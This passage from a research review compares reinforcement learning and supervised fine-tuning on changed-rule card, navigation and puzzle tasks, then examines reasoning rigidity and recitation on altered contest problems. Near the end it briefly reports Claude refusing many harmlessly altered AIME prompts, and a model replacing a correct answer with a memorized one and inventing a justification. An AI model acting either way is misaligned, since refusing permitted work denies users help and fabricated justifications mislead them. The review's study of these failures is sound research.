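The model had up to five attempts at each hand. After a wrong formula, the verifier replied that it was incorrect, and the model tried again with its earlier attempts and the replies in its context. A correct formula earned 5 points. A legal formula with the wrong total lost 1 point, one with numbers from outside the hand lost 2, and any other illegal formula lost 3. The test also allowed several attempts and counted a hand as solved if any of them succeeded, so the card scores are not pass@1.

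In the companion task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real streets in New York, choosing at each point whether to go forward, turn or stop. It names turns by compass direction in training, such as "north" or "southeast", but has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in the test, where the prompt lists the permitted words. Both tasks have text and image versions.

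These are the results under the changed rules. The card scores are the percentage of hands the model solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps it got right.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

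### How much reinforcement learning gained

The results go in the same direction in all four rows, which is some evidence of a real effect. But on the text cards, reinforcement learning gained only 3.5 points, and the trained model still failed on 85% of the hands.

The gain may also be within the noise. The three text scores correspond to 27, 35 and 8 hands out of 234, the number of test hands in a later replication. If Chu and colleagues used the same number, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved eight more hands than the starting model. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so this row can't establish a gain by itself. The 8-point fall after SFT is more than three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be noise.

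Most of the gain also depends on having several attempts. In separate runs with equal computation, Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts allowed. The score under the new rule rose by only 0.48 points with one attempt, compared with 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. With more attempts, a model that begins by counting a king as 10 can switch to 13 once the verifier rejects its formula. Learning to correct a rejected answer is useful, but it is a different skill from reading the rule correctly the first time.

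The comparison may have been unfair to SFT, because the SFT examples contained no failed attempts to learn from. Chu and colleagues therefore ran SFT on examples that included errors and the verifier's replies, but the score under the new rule still fell.

The navigation gain is larger, at 11 points for text, but the rule change is also easier. A typical instruction, "First, turn right to face north," contains both the training answer and the test answer. The model only has to pick "right" instead of "north", with no unfamiliar numbers or new geometry. The starting model already got 80.8% of steps correct, so reinforcement learning made an existing ability more reliable.

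After more SFT, the model tended to keep using compass directions. In one published failure from the image version, the instruction is to turn right to face northwest, and the model answers "northwest" even though the prompt permits only left and right turns. This is a clear case of recitation. However, the score of 1.3% probably overstates the damage. Going forward is the same command under both rules, so a model with the old habit should still get those steps right. But the published routes begin with a turn, and a run ends when the model has used up its two attempts, so a model that fails the first turn never reaches the forward steps.

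Chu and colleagues also made changes that should not affect the answer. They trained the image model on black suits and tested it on red ones, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2% and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When the model navigated other cities, reinforcement learning raised the number of completed routes from 3 to 14 out of 18, and SFT lowered it to 2. The card result is weak evidence about how well SFT generalises, because SFT never learned the image game properly. Its score stayed at or below about 30% across a range of learning rates, even under the training rule.

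### The fixed prompt

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the frozen-prompt hypothesis to explain SFT's failure. In the original training, the sentence about face cards was identical in every example, so reading it never helped the model predict the answer. SFT could therefore teach the model to turn cards into formulas and ignore the sentence.

To test this, they built what they call a fake environment, in which the prompt states a new rule but the scorer keeps using the old one. A model passes only if it ignores the new rule. After SFT on answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when the face cards were worth 5. In the fake environment it scored 68%, so it could still solve nearly as many hands, but only by using the old card values.

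Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently, scoring 61% under the training rule, 23% with face cards worth 5, and only 1% in the fake environment. It was not usually applying the old rule successfully, so the hypothesis explains Llama's card results well but Qwen's poorly.

Lin and colleagues then changed the SFT examples in two ways. They varied the rule, so face cards might all be worth 8 in one example and 7, 8 and 9 in another, and always stated the values in the prompt. They also added worked reasoning before the answer. For comparison, they trained models with GRPO after ten initial steps of SFT on worked reasoning, and allowed one attempt per hand.

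They also split up the test. When all face cards are worth 5 or 7, the rule is new but the numbers are within the range that the model has practised. With 12 for all of them, or 11, 12 and 13, both the rule and the numbers are new. Another test keeps the training rule and adds at least one number from 14 to 19. These are the scores for Llama, in percent:

| Training | Training rule | All 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 |
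|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 72 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 86 | 80 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 82 |
| GRPO | 92 | 87 | 83 | 72 | 76 | 65 |

Varying the rule raised Llama's score from zero to 64% when the face cards were worth 5, and from zero to 72% when they were worth 7. SFT can evidently teach a model to read the rule, as long as the rule changes from one example to the next.

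The same model scored only 6% with values of 11, 12 and 13, although it had followed a changed rule with 5 and 7. It also scored 4% under the ordinary rule when the hand contained a large number, so the rule change wasn't the cause. Without written reasoning, these models could hardly do the arithmetic with unfamiliar values. In the original experiment, Chu and colleagues tested only with 11, 12 and 13, and trained their model to answer without worked reasoning. The same difficulty with arithmetic may explain many of the 85% of hands that their model failed after reinforcement learning.

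Worked reasoning made the largest difference, raising Llama's score on the original test with 11, 12 and 13 from 0% to 86% even with the rule fixed during training. A model that first writes down each card's value and then tries combinations has a procedure that works for any values, which a model that has to write the formula immediately lacks. GRPO, whose models also reasoned in writing, reached 76%, so SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning when both used reasoning.

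Training on worked reasoning was not enough in the second task, Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The test changed the words for the moves, much as in the navigation task, replacing the "up", "down", "left" and "right" of the training prompts with letters, digits or arbitrary symbols. Llama scored 0% on all three versions after SFT on bare answers, and 21% to 43% after SFT on worked reasoning. Varying the words during training raised the scores to 85% to 91% without reasoning, and to at least 95% with it.

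A contradiction in the prompt may also have contributed to the original failure. In Chu and colleagues' printed example of the new rule, the task description makes the face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, but the output instructions still give their value as 10. This may only be a mistake in the figure. Lin and colleagues' template states the same rule in both places, and SFT on bare answers still failed, so the contradiction can't be the main cause.

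### Where the worked reasoning came from

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise as strongly as reinforcement learning if the examples are good enough. Their card results support this, but the good examples came from reinforcement learning. They first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on each game, sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the correct ones as worked reasoning for SFT. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on an ability to follow changed rules from one model to another, but it doesn't show that the researchers could have produced the examples as easily without reinforcement learning.

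The comparison with GRPO also has weaknesses. On Sokoban, the Llama model trained with GRPO solved only 43% of puzzles even with the usual words, compared with 99% for SFT on worked reasoning. It had barely learned the task, so its low scores with new words (10% to 28%) are little evidence of how reinforcement learning generalises. For every method, Lin and colleagues also report the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best average score across the tests, including the changed ones. This inflates all the scores somewhat, and a developer without those tests couldn't choose a checkpoint this way.

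### The point at which SFT stops

Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that had already had some SFT, and the amount of SFT mattered a great deal.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, repeated the card experiment and tested the model at successive points during SFT. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's score under the new rule rose to 17.52% early on, then fell to 8.97% while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning then raised the score under the new rule to 15.38%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were about 19.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. They interpret this as reinforcement learning restoring what too much SFT has damaged, without adding anything fundamentally new.

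The first half of that reading is well supported. The second half relies on comparing the RL-trained model with the best of many SFT checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the changed-rule test. With 234 hands, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the highest of several noisy scores will usually be too high. A 2-point gap between the best SFT checkpoint and the RL-trained model is therefore no evidence that the SFT checkpoint was better.

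A follow-up with the same lead author, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), has a more informative experiment. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training problems.) The team started GRPO from 16 different SFT checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B and measured accuracy under both rules before and after, which gives 16 four-way comparisons. Four of them, in percent:

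| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before GRPO | Training rule, after | New rule, before GRPO | New rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 20.59 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 800 | 46.58 | 47.74 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
| 1,300 | 60.70 | 57.26 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1,600 | 67.52 | 73.08 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

GRPO raised the score under the new rule when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the other eight. Most of the individual differences are within the noise, but eight gains in a row with losses on both sides are unlikely to be due to chance. From checkpoint 1,600, reinforcement learning made the model better at the practised rule and worse at the new one, as one would expect if practice under a single rule strengthens the habit of using it.

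Chu and colleagues found the same limit. They started reinforcement learning from a navigation model that had gone through far too much SFT and got under 1% of steps right with the new words. Its score did not recover.

Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a balance of successes and failures to learn from. In their main experiment, with Llama, that meant an accuracy of roughly 40% to 80% under the training rule. The Qwen results don't fit that range, since GRPO helped when accuracy was between 32% and 57% and did harm when it was between 61% and 68%. So reinforcement learning helps within some range of accuracy, but nobody can yet predict that range.

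### What remains of the contrast

Three research teams have found that SFT on answers without reasoning, under one fixed rule, makes a model worse at following a different rule, both in card games and in tasks where the words for actions change. Reinforcement learning does less damage under similar conditions and sometimes helps. But SFT's disadvantage disappears when its examples include worked reasoning and varied rules, in the two games where researchers have checked. The difference that Chu and colleagues' title attributes to the training method therefore comes largely from the training data.

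Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the same conclusion in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, although they measure how well training on mathematics carries over to other subjects, not how well models follow changed rules. They note that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning. When Ren, Wang and colleagues trained models on such reasoning, scores outside mathematics often dipped at first and recovered only after several passes through the data. Stopping after one pass can therefore make the dip look like a permanent failure.

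They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like making 24. Its score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH problems and from 37.5% to 43.8% on a programming benchmark, but fell from 64.2% to 61.3% on an instruction-following benchmark. The instruction-following benchmark is the closest of the three to a changed-rule test, so better reasoning in general doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the prompt more closely.

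The amount of data matters as well. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at each problem while SFT gets one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT on as many sampled solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 in all. SFT then did about as well as reinforcement learning on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model. As in the card experiment, the best SFT data came mostly from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

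*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that take images, proposes that reinforcement learning generalizes better because it in effect selects examples of medium difficulty. The model learns mainly from problems that it solves only some of the time. If that is right, a developer could get some of the same benefit by choosing SFT examples of medium difficulty.

Data may not explain the whole difference, though. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, so that both methods learn from solutions the model wrote itself. On a synthetic task with the kind of problem the model had practised, GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds, each with new answers from the updated model, closed only 3.2 points of that gap. On unfamiliar problems the comparison was inconclusive, because too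 many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

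## Contest problems and classic puzzles with one condition changed

Reasoning in writing helped the card-playing models follow a changed rule, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that long reasoning often made models worse at following a changed condition in contest problems and classic puzzles. The paper changed one condition in each problem and compared models with and without long reasoning. Several models that reasoned at length identified the new condition, then argued against it and solved the familiar problem instead. Jang and colleagues call this reasoning rigidity, and they conclude that various kinds of reinforcement learning make it worse. The paper gives good evidence of rigidity in some models, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning causes it.

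### How the 164 problems came about

The test set has 164 problems. Of these, 34 are adapted from AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, and 50 from MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH test problems. The other 80 are puzzles on ten classic themes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each original math problem. Each variant had to add an unusual condition that changed both the solution and the answer, and changing a number was not enough. This produced 450 AIME variants and 650 MATH500 variants. A reasoning model, o4-mini (the appendix names o3-mini), then judged whether each variant was consistent, solvable and different from its original. After selection, 34 AIME variants and 50 MATH500 variants remained, about one in thirteen overall.

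One of the survivors asks for the minimum of *x*⁴ + 4*y*² + 4*z*⁴, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive and *xyz* = 2. A standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives 16. The variant adds the condition *x* = 1, which leaves *y* = 2/*z* and a function of one variable:

1 + 16/*z*² + 4*z*⁴

Its minimum is 1 + 12 · 2^(2/3), or about 20.05. A model that goes straight to the inequality will still answer 16.

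The puzzles are much easier than their originals. In one, a solver with a balance scale must say which of 12 coins is heavier, with the added condition that all the coins are identical. In another, the solver must measure 3 gallons, and one of the jugs holds exactly 3 gallons.

### Infertile rabbits and a puzzle that is not the Tower of Hanoi

Fibonacci's rabbit problem starts with one newborn pair. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the changed version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so there is still one pair at the end. The model treated this as Fibonacci's original problem and counted offspring that the rabbits couldn't have.

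The other failure concerns the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move all the others out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top of it. The number of moves for *n* discs is therefore

*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

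The model treated the changed puzzle as the Tower of Hanoi, despite an explicit statement in the prompt that it was not. This disclaimer should have made the change obvious, but it may also have made the mistake more likely by putting the classic puzzle's name in the prompt.

Jang and colleagues sort such failures into three patterns. In the first, the model drifts between different readings of the question. In the second, it treats the prompt as containing a typing or translation error. In the third, it follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

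### Measuring whether the model noticed

A model can fail a changed problem because it overlooked the change or because it noticed the change and ignored it. To separate these, Jang and colleagues use a measure called p-pass@1, where the *p* stands for perception:

p-pass@1 = (correct answers whose reasoning registers the new condition) / (all answers whose reasoning registers it)

GPT-4o-mini judges whether an answer recognizes the changed condition by checking the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning for anything resembling a step in the reference solution. This serves a similar purpose to the comprehension checks of Wu and colleagues but is a looser test, because a model can take a step that the old and new solutions share without recognizing the change.

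The contamination ratio tracks the reasoning itself:

contamination ratio = (paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the new one) / (all paragraphs)

Contamination made little difference to p-pass@1 up to a ratio of about 40%, but above that p-pass@1 fell steeply. So a model can consider the old problem for a while and still recover. In wrong answers, later reasoning was more contaminated than earlier reasoning. This doesn't establish that the contamination caused the error, since any answer that ends at the old solution will contain paragraphs resembling it.

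### With thinking on and off

Some models have a switch for "thinking", which makes them write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Others come in pairs, one model built for long reasoning and a related one that isn't. These are the pass@1 scores on the changed problems, in percent, averaged over 16 samples per problem:

| Without → with long reasoning | Changed AIME | Changed MATH500 | Puzzles |
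|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 43.38 → 29.60 | 47.13 → 30.63 | 67.66 → 37.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, off → on | 42.65 → 20.77 | 53.50 → 23.25 | 64.53 → 37.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 50.74 → 46.72 | 36.00 → 32.00 | 73.28 → 52.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | 52.21 → 46.12 | 49.80 → 47.95 | 65.94 → 65.63 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 45.59 → 39.71 | 47.00 → 38.00 | 53.98 → 50.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 45.77 → 42.46 | 40.88 → 34.75 | 30.23 → 38.36 |

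Nearly every score falls, but by very different amounts. The two Qwen3 models lose between 14 and 30 points. On the puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash loses a negligible 0.3 points, and QwQ-32B beats the model it is paired with by 8 points.

The puzzle result for Qwen3-32B is the strongest in the table. The drop is 30 points, or about 24 of the 80 puzzles, which is more than six standard errors if the published margins are standard errors. The model's reasoning included the new condition in 96.33% of answers with thinking on, against 84.21% with it off, so misreading the puzzles doesn't explain the drop. The 14-point drop on the AIME problems is weaker evidence because it amounts to about five of 34 problems, and only 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

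QwQ-32B has a higher pass@1 on the puzzles than its partner but a slightly lower p-pass@1, at 39.12% against 40.90%. The second measure counts only answers that registered the changed condition, which were 97.66% of QwQ-32B's answers and 72.97% of its partner's. QwQ-32B's score therefore probably includes harder cases that its partner's score leaves out. Because a model can register more changed conditions, answer more puzzles correctly and still look more rigid on p-pass@1, pass@1 is the safer measure for comparing models.

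### Errors in the answer keys

Jang and colleagues print six of the changed mathematics problems with their keys, and three of the six are defective.

One asks for all real solutions of

(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) = 2

given that *x* is not 1. The key gives 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution.

Another assigns the digits 1 to 9 to the letters *a* to *i*, requires the first six letters to be consecutive integers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*) / *ghi*. The worked solution uses the digits 2 to 7 for the first six letters and arrives at 1/36. The digits 1 to 6 do better:

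(1·5·6 − 2·3·4) / (7·8·9) = 6/504 = 1/84

The third problem is to find the least value of *a* + *b*, where *b* can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because *b* can always be chosen closer to 1, but the answer key gives the limit as the answer.

Exact matching makes this worse. A program stripped units and the like from each mathematics answer, then compared it with the key. The answer to one AIME problem about two swimmers crossing a river is 550, and the answer to its variant is 264(√749 − 7)/√851. A model that simplified this expression differently, or gave 184.3 metres, could easily have been marked wrong.

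Six printed examples can't establish the error rate in all 84, but they give reason to doubt differences of a few problems in the mathematics scores. The errors may also affect the two modes unequally. A model that thinks longer is more likely to notice that −1 is not allowed, and the key then marks its correct answer wrong. That could account for part of the gap on the AIME problems, where Qwen3-32B's scores in the two modes differ by five problems.

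The puzzles have a different weakness. In one, a garage with infinitely many parking spaces is only partly full, and the solver must say how the attendant can make room for a new car. The reference answer is to use an empty space. The classic answer, from Hilbert's hotel, is to move every car along by one. This also works here, though it is unnecessary, so a judge who marks it wrong is penalizing inefficiency rather than an incorrect answer.

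Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, reused the set but removed ambiguous items, keeping 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. On the remaining puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model built for long reasoning, scored 73.33%, twice what the much larger Qwen3-32B scored on the full set with thinking on. Because the models differ, filtering alone can't explain the gap, but a small reasoning model can follow most of these changed conditions.

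### Stopping the model early

If the reasoning goes wrong as it gets longer, cutting it short should help. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B. When the model reached a limit, they inserted a sentence saying that the user had little time and the model had to answer now. The limits are in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which are usually a little shorter than a word. The scores are pass@1 in percent:

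| Limit on thinking (AIME / MATH500) | Changed AIME | Original AIME | Changed MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forced stop | 29.60 | 72.79 | 30.63 | 85.50 |
| 10,000 / 6,000 tokens | 36.03 | 57.35 | 34.00 | 81.00 |
| 6,000 / 4,000 tokens | 39.71 | 50.00 | 36.00 | 76.50 |
| 2,000 / 2,000 tokens | 51.47 | 28.68 | 42.00 | 68.00 |

Every cut to the token limit raised accuracy on the changed problems and lowered it on the originals. With 2,000 tokens, the model scored higher on the changed AIME problems than the 43.38% it scored with thinking switched off, so a little thinking helped and the later thinking lowered accuracy. The changed AIME problems must be far easier than the originals, since the model solved half of them within a limit that left it under 30% on the originals. Difficulty therefore can't explain why it did so badly on the changed versions when its thinking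 wasn't limited.

No single token limit suits both kinds of problem. A limit of 2,000 tokens would raise the score on the changed AIME problems by 22 points but lower it on the ordinary ones by 44, and ordinary problems are far more common.

The benefit also doesn't extend to every model. On the changed MATH500 problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 26.50% at its low reasoning-effort setting to 38.50% at high. The main comparison uses the low-effort scores, so it shows o4-mini at its worst. Lee and colleagues tested a more selective stopping rule, which ended the reasoning when the model's internal state changed abruptly while it was confident of its next word. On the filtered mathematics problems, this lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 48.08% to 33.08% and left Qwen3-4B's at 56.54%. They suggest that a model is often most confident when it has settled on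 the wrong problem. Inserting a sentence that told the model to reconsider its direction worked better, raising the 7B model's accuracy to 54.62%.

### Whether reinforcement learning is to blame

Qwen3-32B uses the same parameters with thinking on or off, so both modes reflect whatever reinforcement learning the model received. The 30-point drop on puzzles with thinking on shows that long reasoning hurts this model on these items, but not how the model would have done before reinforcement learning, with or without long reasoning.

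The pairs of separate models don't include the starting model either. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of V3, not from the chat model in the table, so the two differ by all the training each received separately.

An appendix comes closer, with several models that other groups trained from the Qwen2.5 family. Jang and colleagues compare them with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the pass@1 scores in percent:

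| Model | Changed AIME | Changed MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.47 | 38.00 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.01 | 40.50 |
| Eurus-PRIME | 40.44 | 42.38 |
| RM-R1 | 44.26 | 26.50 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 33.46 | 22.62 |
| Satori-7B | 4.92 | 37.25 |

On the AIME variants every trained model scores lower, but on the MATH500 variants two of the five score higher. Satori's 4.92%, compared with its 37.25%, looks more like a formatting failure than a reasoning failure. RM-R1 is designed to judge other models' answers, so it is an odd choice for a test of problem solving. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, not to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Instruct model has had extra training in following instructions, which these problems call for. Open-Reasoner-Zero never had that training, so its scores can't reflect a loss of it.

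The results at other sizes are no clearer. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.90% on the changed AIME problems, against 45.77% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its MATH500 scores and margins are identical to those of a 7B model, which is almost certainly a copying error. At 1.5 billion parameters, the reasoning model DeepScaleR scored much higher than Qwen2.5, with 33.82% against 24.63% on the changed AIME problems and 33.38% against 20.25% on the changed MATH500 problems.

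Jang and colleagues concede that they haven't identified which part of reinforcement learning is responsible, and the data don't establish that any part is. To find out, someone would have to run the four-way comparison on a single model, with the same limit on reasoning before and after training.

Using o4-mini as both filter and test subject is less of a problem than it seems, because its 19.12% on the changed AIME problems was the lowest score in the main comparison. Filtering would normally raise the model's own score, since the problems it can't handle drop out. The filter's prompt showed the original and the variant side by side, whereas the test showed only the variant. A model that handles the variant in the first setting but fails it in the second probably fails more because it overlooks or disregards the change than because it can't do the mathematics.

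### When an odd condition looks like a typing error

A person who reads that some rabbits are permanently infertile, and is then asked how many there will be in a year, may reasonably suspect a mistake. Users do make mistakes, and a helpful assistant often answers the question they meant to ask. With AIME problems, a model has another reason to suspect a mistake if it gets an answer such as 264(√749 − 7)/√851, because AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999. A human tutor would ask whether the problem was stated correctly, but the model can't, because the benchmark allows only one reply.

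Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the model that the problem had no typos and that it must follow the instructions as written. They tried three wordings of this hint on Qwen3-32B with thinking on. Accuracy rose from 29.60% to between 36.03% and 42.65% on the changed AIME problems, and from 30.63% to between 32.00% and 40.50% on the changed MATH500 problems.

The researchers stress that the rigid behaviour persisted, but the best hint brought the AIME score to within a point of the score with thinking off and closed 60% of the gap on MATH500. Accuracy on the original problems stayed the same or rose slightly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because picking the best of three hints slightly overstates its effect and the mode with thinking off never received a hint. Even so, much of this model's rigidity on mathematics may be a misguided attempt to accommodate the user.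 The researchers didn't test the hints on the puzzles, where the drop was largest.

In a larger test, ruling out errors helped much less. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese, mostly brain-teasers and children's puzzles, and changed a key condition in each. One problem asks when two cars will meet if they set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart. In the variant, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. People wrote the variants, and moderators checked that each had only one reasonable answer.

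DeepSeek R1 scored 86.46% on the originals and 22.66% on the variants, and OpenAI's o1 scored 86.08% and 29.87%. Some of this drop comes from the selection, since Yan and colleagues chose originals that strong models could already solve. They then told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and must be taken literally. With this instruction, R1's score on the variants rose only to 26.33%, and o1's to 41.01%. Averaged over all the models, the drop from the originals without the instruction shrank from 52 points to 47.

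The instruction to be literal also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 81.90% to 44.43%. Yan and colleagues observed that models became pedantic, for instance disputing the meaning of "fair" when asked whether a game was fair.

Showing o1 the original problem and its solution first, together with the instruction, raised its score on the variants to 49.37%. This fits the o4-mini result, since seeing both versions makes it easier to treat the change as intended. But o1 still failed about half of these elementary problems after seeing the original and being told that nothing was wrong, so suspecting a typo can't explain those failures.

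The 32 variants with no solution were the hardest. Without help, o1 recognised 13.75% of them as unsolvable and R1 recognised 3.13%. With the instruction and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5, which doesn't use long reasoning, rose from 13.13% to 58.13%, while R1 reached only 11.25%. R1's low rate could come from training that always rewarded it for producing an answer, but Yan and colleagues didn't test a starting model either.

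In their results, thinking made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.83% on the variants with thinking off and 25.06% with it on, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.39% with it off and 23.80% with it on. On the puzzles of Jang and colleagues, thinking lowered the same Claude model's score by 20 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which problems the testers choose.

### Trivial puzzles and a control for familiarity

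None of these tests can rule out that the changed problem is harder for some unrelated reason. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) added a control for this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They edited 97 well-known puzzles as lightly as possible to make the answers obvious, and called the results unpuzzles. For 64 of the unpuzzles, they also wrote a version with the same logic but a different story.

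One classic puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because two of the counts would have to reach zero, and their difference would then be divisible by 3. Meetings never change the remainder when the difference between two counts is divided by 3, and no two of the starting counts differ by a multiple of 3. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon. The version with a new story has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who change allegiance in the same way.

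These are the scores on the 64 puzzles for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle with a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this experiment did better with the new story. The logic and the answer are the same in both versions, so the difference between the last two columns is a fairly clean measure of how much the familiar wording lowered scores. The difference is 19 points for GPT-4o but only 5 to 9 for o1, R1 and o3, which were trained for long reasoning and were less prone to recite a memorized answer here.

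The Gemini pair shows why the control matters. The thinking version scored 17 points lower than the ordinary one on the unpuzzles, but it also scored 22 points lower with the new story, where there was no famous puzzle to recite. Familiar wording lowered its score by 12 points, compared with 17 for the ordinary version, so its problem was something more general than recitation. Without the control, its lower score on the unpuzzles would look like more of the rigidity that Jang and colleagues describe.

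Human annotators also checked the solutions for material from the original puzzles. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 answers and in 76 of GPT-4o's. In 22 of o1's answers and 31 of GPT-4o's, the model gave almost exactly the old solution and got the unpuzzle wrong. Checking only final answers misses some of the recitation. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 recited the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon ending, and correctly answered yes, but it didn't prove this because it never showed how the chameleons could get there.

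Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar advantage for reasoning models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.73% and GPT-4o solved 29.53%. o3 alone solved 48 variants, and GPT-4o alone solved 3. But o3 is also newer and generally stronger, so neither this comparison nor the one between the same two models on the unpuzzles isolates the effect of long reasoning, let alone of reinforcement learning.

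The studies conflict less than they seem to. Turning on long reasoning within a single model seriously hurt Qwen3's performance but had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Newer generations of models that reason at length do better on changed puzzles than older ones. These findings can both be true if newer models are stronger in general but some still overthink problems that the change has made trivial.

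### Changed puzzles in 2026

The 2026 studies use related designs and don't repeat the comparison between thinking on and off, but they show that recitation still occurs. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved famous probability puzzles almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox. Their accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the story was disguised but the probabilistic structure stayed the same. In one altered problem, several models gave the classic advice to switch, although the right choice was not to. Some of the stronger models recognised the source puzzle despite the disguise, which can help when the structure is unchanged but mislead them when it has changed.

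*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses problems so that the model must find a different quantity from the one the original asked for. Models sometimes gave the original answer anyway. In one case, a model correctly derived −1, then replaced it with 20, the answer to the original problem, and constructed a justification for it. Models gave the original answer more often on MATH500 and variants of GSM8K than on AIME 2025. Older problems have had more time to get into training data, so the pattern suggests that memorizing particular answers is one cause.

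In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the problems themselves. They found that frontier models were largely resilient, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, failed in a variety of ways. A model could pass this test by recovering the original problem and solving it, but that approach fails when a condition has changed.

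*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tests for memory by removing clues from published logic puzzles, so that the original solution is still valid but others become valid too. A model that remembered the original solution should favour it. Qwen3-1.7B, an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the original solution only 0.2 to 1.3 points more often than predicted by a forecast that didn't rely on memory, well within the margin of about 5 points. Nobody knows whether these models had seen the puzzles in training. If they had, they hadn't retained the solutions strongly enough to affect their answers noticeably. A puzzle as famous as Fibonacci's rabbits, which comes with a name and a method as well as an answer, may influence models in a way that an ordinary published puzzle does not.

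## Problems where the practised method stops working

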